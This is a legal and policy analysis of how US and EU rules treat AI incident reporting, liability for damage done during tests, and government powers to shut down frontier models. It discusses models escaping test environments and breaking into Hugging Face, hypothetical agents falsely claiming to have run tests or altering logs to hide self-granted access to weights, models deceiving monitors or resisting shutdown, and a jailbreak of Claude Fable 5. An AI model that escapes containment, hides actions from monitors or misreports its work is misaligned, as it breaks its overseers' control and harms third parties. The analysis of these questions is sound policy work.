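Whether this duty covers frontier models depends on how a company supplies them. The regulation applies to software placed on the EU market and to any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the software needs to work. It could therefore cover a model that runs behind a phone app, or weights sold to businesses, but it probably doesn't cover a chatbot available only through a web page. It also may not treat every jailbreak as a "vulnerability". A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over its user's files looks like an ordinary security flaw, but one that produces instructions for making a toxin is harder to describe that way.

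### Five events under the reporting rules

| Event | SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red team finds a jailbreak in-house | No report | No report | No report |
| A stranger publishes the same jailbreak | No report | No report | No report |
| A thief copies the weights | Report only if death or bodily injury results | Report within 72 hours | Report within 5 days |
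| A model deceives its monitors in ordinary use | Report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Report only if a listed harm or breach follows |
| A test escapes its environment | Report only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm | Report if the developer has lost control | Report if it causes a serious breach or another listed harm |

A published jailbreak is more dangerous than a private one because criminals can copy it, but the US texts and the Code treat both the same way. Publication alone would not trigger a report under the Cyber Resilience Act either, though the developer might have to report within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using the method.

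The state laws are weakest on stolen weights. A thief can remove a model's safeguards and keep the copy for years, and the developer may never learn whether it contributed to a death. If a report arrives at all, it will probably be too late for the government to help with the theft.

Deception in ordinary use is reportable only if it is serious. Suppose an AI agent that writes code for its own developer claims to have run a test it skipped. That is deceptive, but it doesn't subvert the company's monitoring. If the agent instead altered its activity logs to hide that it had given itself access to the model's weights, the developer would struggle to justify not reporting it.

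### The case for reporting flaws before they cause harm

Earlier versions of the New York and California laws covered more incidents. New York's act as first signed included incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review, but the 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's. California had narrowed its own bill in September 2025, limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this limit among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

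The main argument for a broader duty is that governments know much less about these models than the companies do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, argues that requiring companies to report serious events they might otherwise be reluctant to disclose helps close this gap and can settle factual disagreements about the risks. A rule that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage may produce none for years. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must send legislators an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the summary could well be empty. Early reports would also let officials warn other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

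LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not require a developer to tell the emergency office about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has already recognized the danger. The law does protect certain employees who report such a danger, so one of them may tell the attorney general about it even if her employer lawfully keeps it to itself.

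Opponents of a broader duty have good arguments too. A red team using automated tools can find hundreds of jailbreaks in a week, most of them trivial, and a small state office could not sort them. A collection of working attacks would also be a target for theft. And if companies had to report every finding, and a report might lead to a lawsuit or a shutdown order, they would have another reason to test less. Polinsky and Shavell's model supports this last worry. Keeping reports confidential would reduce the problem but not remove it.

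These objections are much stronger for jailbreaks than for stolen weights or models that escape during tests. Thefts and escapes should be rare, a company can describe them without revealing an attack method, and it can't avoid a theft by testing its models less. A sensible law would require reports of unauthorized access to weights and of any model that enters a computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. For jailbreaks, it could require a report only when a flaw creates a catastrophic risk and the company has failed to reduce that risk within, say, 30 days. Companies would then have a reason to repair the flaws they find, although some might still prefer not to look for them.

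Singer, Bateman and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By then, several developers had disclosed tests in which their models reached real targets.

### The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the attacker took more than 17,000 actions within hours, and that it was unclear whether it had taken customer or partner data. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

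OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers to a test. The test measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype could hack, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking in order to measure their maximum ability. The models left the test environment and reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

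Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI says its own security team also noticed unusual activity. A week later, OpenAI said the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It had found no wider damage to those services.

OpenAI made several separate disclosures:

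- It told Hugging Face and helped with the investigation.
- It began notifying the owners of the other services.
- It reported a previously unknown flaw that its models had exploited to the company that makes the software.
- It published its preliminary findings and promised a technical report. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research agreed to assess the models' behavior and publish their own findings.

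It also took the prototype out of use and tightened its infrastructure controls, which it said would slow its research.

Of the three state laws, only California's reporting duty was in force at the time. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI found the question "far from clear" under all three state laws. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury, so the loss-of-control item did not apply. The best argument for a duty to report is that the models subverted OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking, not of deception, so the exception would not apply. But the law requires that the model use "deceptive techniques" against the developer, and breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive.

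OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories were expected to follow it from August 2025, although the European Commission was not due to start enforcing it until August 2026. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had five days to report it to the European AI Office.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the incident would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control. OpenAI published its account on July 21. Counted from that date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 24 and California's 15-day deadline on August 5, so a duty to report might not have led to earlier disclosure. It would have mattered more for events that no outsider had noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had carried out a months-long breakout before the hack.

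OpenAI had made a similar disclosure the day before its Hugging Face announcement, when it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' production systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Meta also disclosed a breakout.

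These announcements weaken the claim that companies will stay silent unless the law requires them to report. But OpenAI made its announcement after the victim had gone public and called the police, when silence would have been risky. A company whose model broke into a system without anyone noticing would face less pressure to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, The Next Web reported.

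### When an outside evaluator runs the test

OpenAI was testing its own models, but outside evaluators also test frontier models, and the reporting rules fit those tests poorly. Suppose a government institute tests a company's model with the cyber safeguards off, and the model tricks the staff of a real business into giving it access to the business's systems, but nobody is hurt.

Under California's law, the company would probably not have to report the intrusion, because the model deceived a stranger and the law covers only deception of the developer. The FRONTIER Act might not require a report either, because the institute was running the model and the company could argue that it had not itself lost control. The bill requires developers, but not evaluators, to report, although an evaluator could use the channel open to the public. As more testing moves to outside bodies, legislators should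 state who must report when an evaluator's test goes wrong.

### Who is liable for damage done by a test

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and lets some victims sue for damages. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the act would probably have covered what OpenAI's models did if a person had done it. But no employee appears to have meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. A prosecutor would have to argue that a company intends whatever its models do on its behalf, and US courts have not settled that question.

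In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, so the ruling gives little guidance on a model that picks its own target. The act also expressly bars civil claims for negligent software design, which would have been the most obvious way to avoid the problem of intent.

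British law may have the same gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real cyber harm. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 was not written with such releases in mind.

A negligence claim doesn't require intent. Hugging Face could argue that a company running hacking tests with the safeguards off should have expected the models to try to escape, and should have contained them better. Suppose a fully separate network would have cost $3 million and reduced the chance of an escape causing $100 million in damage from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Leaving it out would have been careless, because the expected loss it prevented, $4.5 million, is more than it cost. Since July 2026, no frontier developer can plausibly claim that it couldn't foresee such an escape. Rule 407 would prevent Hugging Face from using OpenAI's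 later controls to prove negligence, but not from using what OpenAI knew before the test.

Damages may be the bigger obstacle, because a court might reject a claim for purely financial losses. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time, investigation and repairs, and perhaps lost business. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that courts allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He would also let such a case reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The second proposal would particularly help victims of a failed test, because the evidence about how the company set up the test is in its own files. A jury could still decide that the company had taken reasonable care.

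A commentary in Tech Policy Press goes further and, like Weil, argues for strict liability because advanced AI is ultrahazardous. Courts may accept this argument more readily for hacking tests than for AI in general, since very few organizations run powerful models with their safeguards off. But if a better-isolated network would remove most of the danger, courts may decide that ordinary negligence rules are enough.

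If strict liability applied only to tests, a developer would have to pay for all the damage its tests caused, but would pay for damage after release only when a victim proved negligence. It could then reduce its liability by testing less and releasing the model anyway. A legislature that adopts strict liability for escaped tests should therefore apply it to the same kind of damage after release.

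Experts cited by The Independent Tribune say victims might sue the company that created an AI agent, the company that deployed it or the company the agent breached, and that these companies could bring claims against one another. If the attack had exposed customers' data, for example, the customers might sue Hugging Face for weak security, and Hugging Face could try to recover the money from OpenAI. A lawsuit between the two companies seems unlikely, because they have cooperated closely and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI.

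If a model breaks into a company's systems during a test, the company might have a claim against either the developer that supplied the model or the outside evaluator that chose the test conditions. The developer would probably say that it had no control over the test, while the evaluator might say that the developer had not warned it how the model could behave. Their contract should specify who pays for damage to outsiders. Without such a term, a small evaluator could face a claim larger than its annual budget and might reasonably decide not to run the most realistic tests.

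## Duties and government powers to shut a model down

A law can require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it can let an official order them to do so. SB 1047 would have required the capability but given no official the power to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would create only that power, and the AI Kill Switch Act would include both the requirement and the power. The requirement applies regardless of what a company's red team finds, but an official with the power to order a shutdown may treat the red team's report as grounds for an order.

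### Full shutdown under SB 1047

Before it began training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The California Legislature defined a full shutdown to include training and every copy or derivative the developer controlled. In practice, the developer would have needed a current list of every running copy, a way to cut each one off, and someone with the authority to do so at any hour.

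The bill let the developer set the conditions for a full shutdown, but the developer had to describe them in detail in its safety protocol and follow the protocol as written. If the protocol for the water-plant model had required a shutdown when any known attack got past the filter more than 5 percent of the time, the red team's jailbreak, which worked in 12 of 100 attempts, would have met that condition. If the protocol had required a shutdown only in case of "uncontrollable danger", the company could have kept the model running. No state official could order a shutdown, although the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

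A sudden shutdown can also hurt people. The bill required the developer to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown. For example, if a hospital group used the model to schedule emergency staff, the developer might have moved that service to an older model first. But the bill did not forbid a shutdown that caused disruption.

Companies that rent out computing power had a similar duty. Once a customer used enough of it to train a covered model, the company had to be able to cut off the machines that customer used to train or run models. This ability was a useful backup if a developer refused to act or lost control of its systems, but the bill did not specify when the computing provider should use it.

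The dispute over open weights was partly about the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might later be shut down. The final text did not justify that fear for a copy on a programmer's own computer, because the original developer doesn't control it. The fear was more reasonable for a startup that fine-tuned a model on the developer's servers, because a full shutdown would have stopped the startup's version too.

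The same limit meant that a developer could publish a model's weights, comply fully with the shutdown duty and still be unable to shut it down.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the shutdown duty in the U.S. House with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

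CISA would have to consider milder measures for less serious risks, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. For the water-plant jailbreak, a company might disable the model's access to industrial equipment and leave the rest of the service running.

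The bill covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in March would not be covered until the following January, and by then the company might have replaced it. CISA could correct this, because it would have to revise the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

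A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working shutdown switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so it could in theory pay the larger fine and keep its model running. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred:

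- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

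The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

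None of these events counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The exclusion protects testers who deliberately provoke a model into resisting shutdown, since each success might otherwise lead to a report or an order. But it may also exclude the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

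The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that this test stopped being controlled when the models reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the test still counted as "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define. The bill's sponsors could settle this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

The exclusion gives a company a reason to find and fix jailbreaks before criminals use them. If the company's own testers find the water-plant jailbreak, the government can't order a halt because of it. If a criminal uses the same jailbreak after release, the model is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and that item on the list requires no minimum amount of harm. Any order would have to be proportionate, so a single misuse shouldn't justify a complete shutdown.

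Outside researchers have more reason to worry, because an emergency order could require a company to suspend accounts the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Jailbreaking often breaks those terms, so CISA's rules should distinguish research from misuse.

The bill probably does not cover a company that only publishes open weights, because its definition requires the company to operate the system and offer access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, officials have been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. However, a shutdown order could not stop copies that people had already downloaded.

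Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, according to Broadband Breakfast, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it if it lapses.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the other U.S. House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access.

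The secretary must find that there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill's usual harm thresholds apply. "Imminent" is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because a risk can be present today even if nobody is planning an attack.

A single jailbreak could therefore be enough to meet the bill's test for halting a model. The red team's report shows that the model can take over a simulated water plant without further help. If the secretary concluded that it could do the same to real plants and cause more than $1 billion in damage, the model would probably meet the test. The secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits or the cost of halting it, although the bill's assessors must consider benefits when they judge a company's precautions.

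The process would begin with a preliminary determination, perhaps after an assessor had referred the danger to the secretary. The secretary would consult the department's under secretary for AI security but would need neither that official's agreement nor a technical assessment.

The company would then receive notice and a chance to be heard and to cure the problem. The secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to cure afterward. It may be hard to tell when a company has cured a jailbreak, because some risk remains even if better monitoring and a new filter reduce the success rate from 12 percent to 1 percent. The order must state the criteria for lifting it, and a target such as "no more than five successes in 1,000 attempts" would be far easier to meet than "the model cannot be jailbroken".

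Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1 and the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing. If both sides use all the time the bill allows, the order would proceed as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 4 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| March 11 | Deadline for the company to request an expedited hearing |
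| April 10 | Deadline for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the secretary renews it |
| October 12 | A first renewal of 90 days lapses unless the secretary renews it again |

The company could speed this up by requesting a hearing. If it did so on March 2, the secretary would have to decide by April 1, and the provisional order would lapse no later than seven days after the decision. The company could also apply to have the order lifted. If it installed a better filter and applied on March 8, the secretary would have to answer by March 22.

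At the hearing, the secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase. In federal contracting rules, where officials use it to suspend contractors temporarily, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." The secretary or a hearing officer the secretary appoints would run the hearing. The secretary, who issued the order, would also make the final decision.

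The commerce secretary can issue a final order only with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons for it. The finding must include a technical assessment that uses the Commerce Department's published methods for judging such risks, but only if the department has published any, which gives it a reason not to. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

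The company could bring an ordinary challenge in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., only after a final order. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days but would have no deadline for its decision. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious" (roughly, if the secretary ignored something important or failed to give a sensible explanation), but not merely because the risk seemed small.

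If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company might never get ordinary court review and could raise only constitutional claims. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but could still halt a model for up to 45 days without defending the evidence before a judge. Congress could reduce this danger by letting a court review a provisional order within, say, 10 days, while the order stays in effect.

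### What an order would reach

Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, as well as models developed later that relied substantially on the suspended model's outputs or weights. A company therefore could not release the model again after lightly retraining and renaming it.

The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and helped them evade it. It might also bind a cloud company that kept hosting the suspended model for the developer. But an unrelated person running downloaded weights isn't acting with the developer, so an order might in principle cover that person's copy without binding that person.

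An order suspending all internal use could also hinder the repair, because the developer's red team could not check whether a new filter worked. The bill doesn't exempt safety testing, although the secretary could write an exemption into an order. An order against deployment alone would interfere less with testing, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation.

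Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. That maximum is also less than the daily revenue of the company in the example. The other penalties are harder to ignore, because a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

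Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to halt a model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A halt ordered outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The provision follows the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it.

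An official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason for halting a model, such as espionage or a danger too small to count as catastrophic. That could make it easier to halt a model over a smaller risk than a larger one. If the AI Kill Switch Act also became law, the homeland security secretary could argue that orders under it respond to a past incident rather than an imminent risk. Congress should decide which secretary is in charge before it passes both bills.

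States could still act, because the clause binds only federal officials. California's November 18 recommendations call for state baseline standards and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The FRONTIER Act's preemption section does not list shutdown powers among the subjects it takes from the states. Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, published an outline on November 19 that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported, but no new bill text has followed.

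### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the FRONTIER Act's harm thresholds, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

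Critics, including Shakeel Hashim in the publication Transformer, said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc. Anthropic answered that the draft's wording on preempting state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

A government that must go to court first can still act quickly, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, without hearing the other side. Proof is the greater difficulty. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will use the water-plant jailbreak in the next 45 days and cause $20 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, and a halt might well be worth its cost. But a judge who required an attack to be more likely than not would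 refuse to order the halt.

Court review would help if officials had misunderstood a test or wanted to punish a company for political reasons. The developer could call its own experts before losing revenue, and the judge would be reviewing someone else's decision. A reasonable compromise would let the commerce secretary halt a model for a few days and then require a court's approval to extend the halt. The statute should require the court to consider the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood.

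Senate negotiators never published their September draft, so it is unclear whether a single jailbreak would have been enough to block a model, whether a block could have taken effect before a hearing, or how long it would have lasted.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may already request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply in Europe, while a recall also aims to end use by existing customers. Neither would have much effect on model weights that people have already downloaded.

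The Commission can first investigate by demanding documents and evaluating the model, either through the ordinary interface or with deeper access, including to source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a possible danger. The Commission may then hold a structured dialogue with the company and make binding any commitments the company offers.

The Act allows the Commission to request risk mitigation if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model must be necessary and appropriate, but the Act sets no separate standard of evidence for it. General EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately. One jailbreak could start an evaluation, but the Commission would have trouble defending a withdrawal if a better filter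 would fix the problem.

Under the Act, these measures are requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine. The maximum fine for the company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend them.

| Text | Who decides first | What must exist | Could the red team's jailbreak be enough? |
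|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The conditions in its own protocol | Yes, if the protocol covered it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident outside testing | No, unless somebody used it outside testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the harm thresholds | Possibly, but harder to prove |
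| Senate draft | The federal government | Not published | Unknown |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A necessary and appropriate measure | Probably only if milder measures would fail |

### Who pays for a mistaken halt

Suppose the secretary halts the water-plant model on March 1, and government testers discover in April that the simulated plant lacked a safety device that every real plant has, so the jailbreak could never have caused a catastrophe. If the model brought in all of the company's $10 billion in annual revenue, the company would have lost about $1.2 billion of it by April 15, and its customers might have lost much more.

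Neither House bill offers compensation. An ordinary claim against the government would probably fail because federal law protects officials' policy judgments from most damages suits. The company could argue that the government had taken its property, but courts rarely order payment for measures against a public danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia destroy ornamental cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards without paying for the trees' value. The EU courts can award damages for unlawful Commission decisions, but the company must prove a sufficiently serious breach of law, so an honest mistake would rarely qualify.

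Customers would probably bear their own losses too, because many contracts excuse a supplier that must obey a government order. A hospital or bank that depends on one model should therefore keep a tested alternative. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require CISA to consider transfers to backup systems.

The possible loss is so large that it could affect testing. If a red-team report raised the chance of a 45-day halt from 1 percent to 10 percent, it would add about $111 million to the company's expected costs. A company that can fix a flaw before an order takes effect has much less reason to fear finding it, so the chance to cure is one of the most important parts of the FRONTIER Act for companies deciding how hard to look.

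Waiting too long to halt a system can also be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after a crash killed 189 people in October 2018. A second crash killed 157 in March 2019, and American regulators grounded the plane three days later. The grounding lasted 20 months, while Boeing repaired the flight-control software and regulators checked the repair. If it took that long to fix a fault engineers could identify, a halt over a partly understood flaw in a model could easily outlast several 90-day orders.

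### Objections to emergency powers

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The FRONTIER Act handles the first two fairly well. It gives the power to the commerce secretary and requires each order to identify the model and describe the restrictions. It is weak on when an order is justified, because almost any catastrophic risk could count as "present". Requiring a credible route to serious harm within a stated period, such as 90 days, would help.

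*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), a separate essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that fear of AI may make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. Endless renewals are possible, which supports this concern, but the expiry dates and the duty to make new findings reduce it. The AI Kill Switch Act would be better with similar limits.

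Supporters reply that the present situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu argues that the government needs both clear authority and a process. The argument for a process is persuasive because the June export controls showed that officials may halt models even without a law written for the purpose, but it doesn't settle how much evidence they should need.

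Other critics, including the Washington Examiner in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), think the switch itself would be dangerous. A mechanism that can stop a widely used model at once would attract attackers, who might use it to cut off hospitals or power companies. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would operate the mechanism, not the government, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn those servers off. The risk would grow if CISA required one central control for everything, so its rules should allow separate controls that need more than one person's approval.

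A shutdown switch also stops only the copies the company can reach. If a model copied itself to somebody else's data center, officials might want to cut the power there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. Officials would first have to find the hardware. Cutting grid power might not shut it down, because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order.

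Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This is largely true of section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act goes further. It would require the government to verify compliance through audits, activity data or inspections, but only after the company said it had carried out an order. CISA could also require regular drills in which staff shut down a test copy, move essential customers to a backup and measure how long it takes.

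## How a reported jailbreak took a model offline in June 2026

In June 2026, six weeks before House members introduced their two shutdown bills, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. No AI statute gave the department that power, so it used export law. The episode is the clearest case so far of a developer facing legal consequences because someone found a flaw in its models. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether the company ignored a warning.

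### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, organizations that use it for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A complete failure of Fable 5's filters could have given those abilities to anyone with an account.

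*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the government already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic then added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being its only cause.

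Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

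Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, on a 1 p.m. call, to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

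The order applied to a customer in Toronto, a French student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

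### Two accounts of the warning

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had warned Amodei about the jailbreak and that he refused to fix it or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official said the company had not taken the request seriously enough (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

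Anthropic wrote the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether the government objected before the release. An official said the administration had tried to delay it, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the date several times and heard no objection.

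Most of these sources are anonymous, and both sides had reputations to protect, but they agree that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and kept the model running while it argued. They dispute whether the company had a real opportunity to repair the flaw. Amazon had apparently told Anthropic about the finding before Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic could have begun work earlier. The 90-minute deadline is harder to defend, because Anthropic and the government later spent more than two weeks agreeing on a repair. The company could have done little in 90 minutes except withdraw the model or disable part of it.

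### What the researchers had found

Amazon's report is not public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who coauthored the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department technical committee. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got useful results another way, partly by hand.

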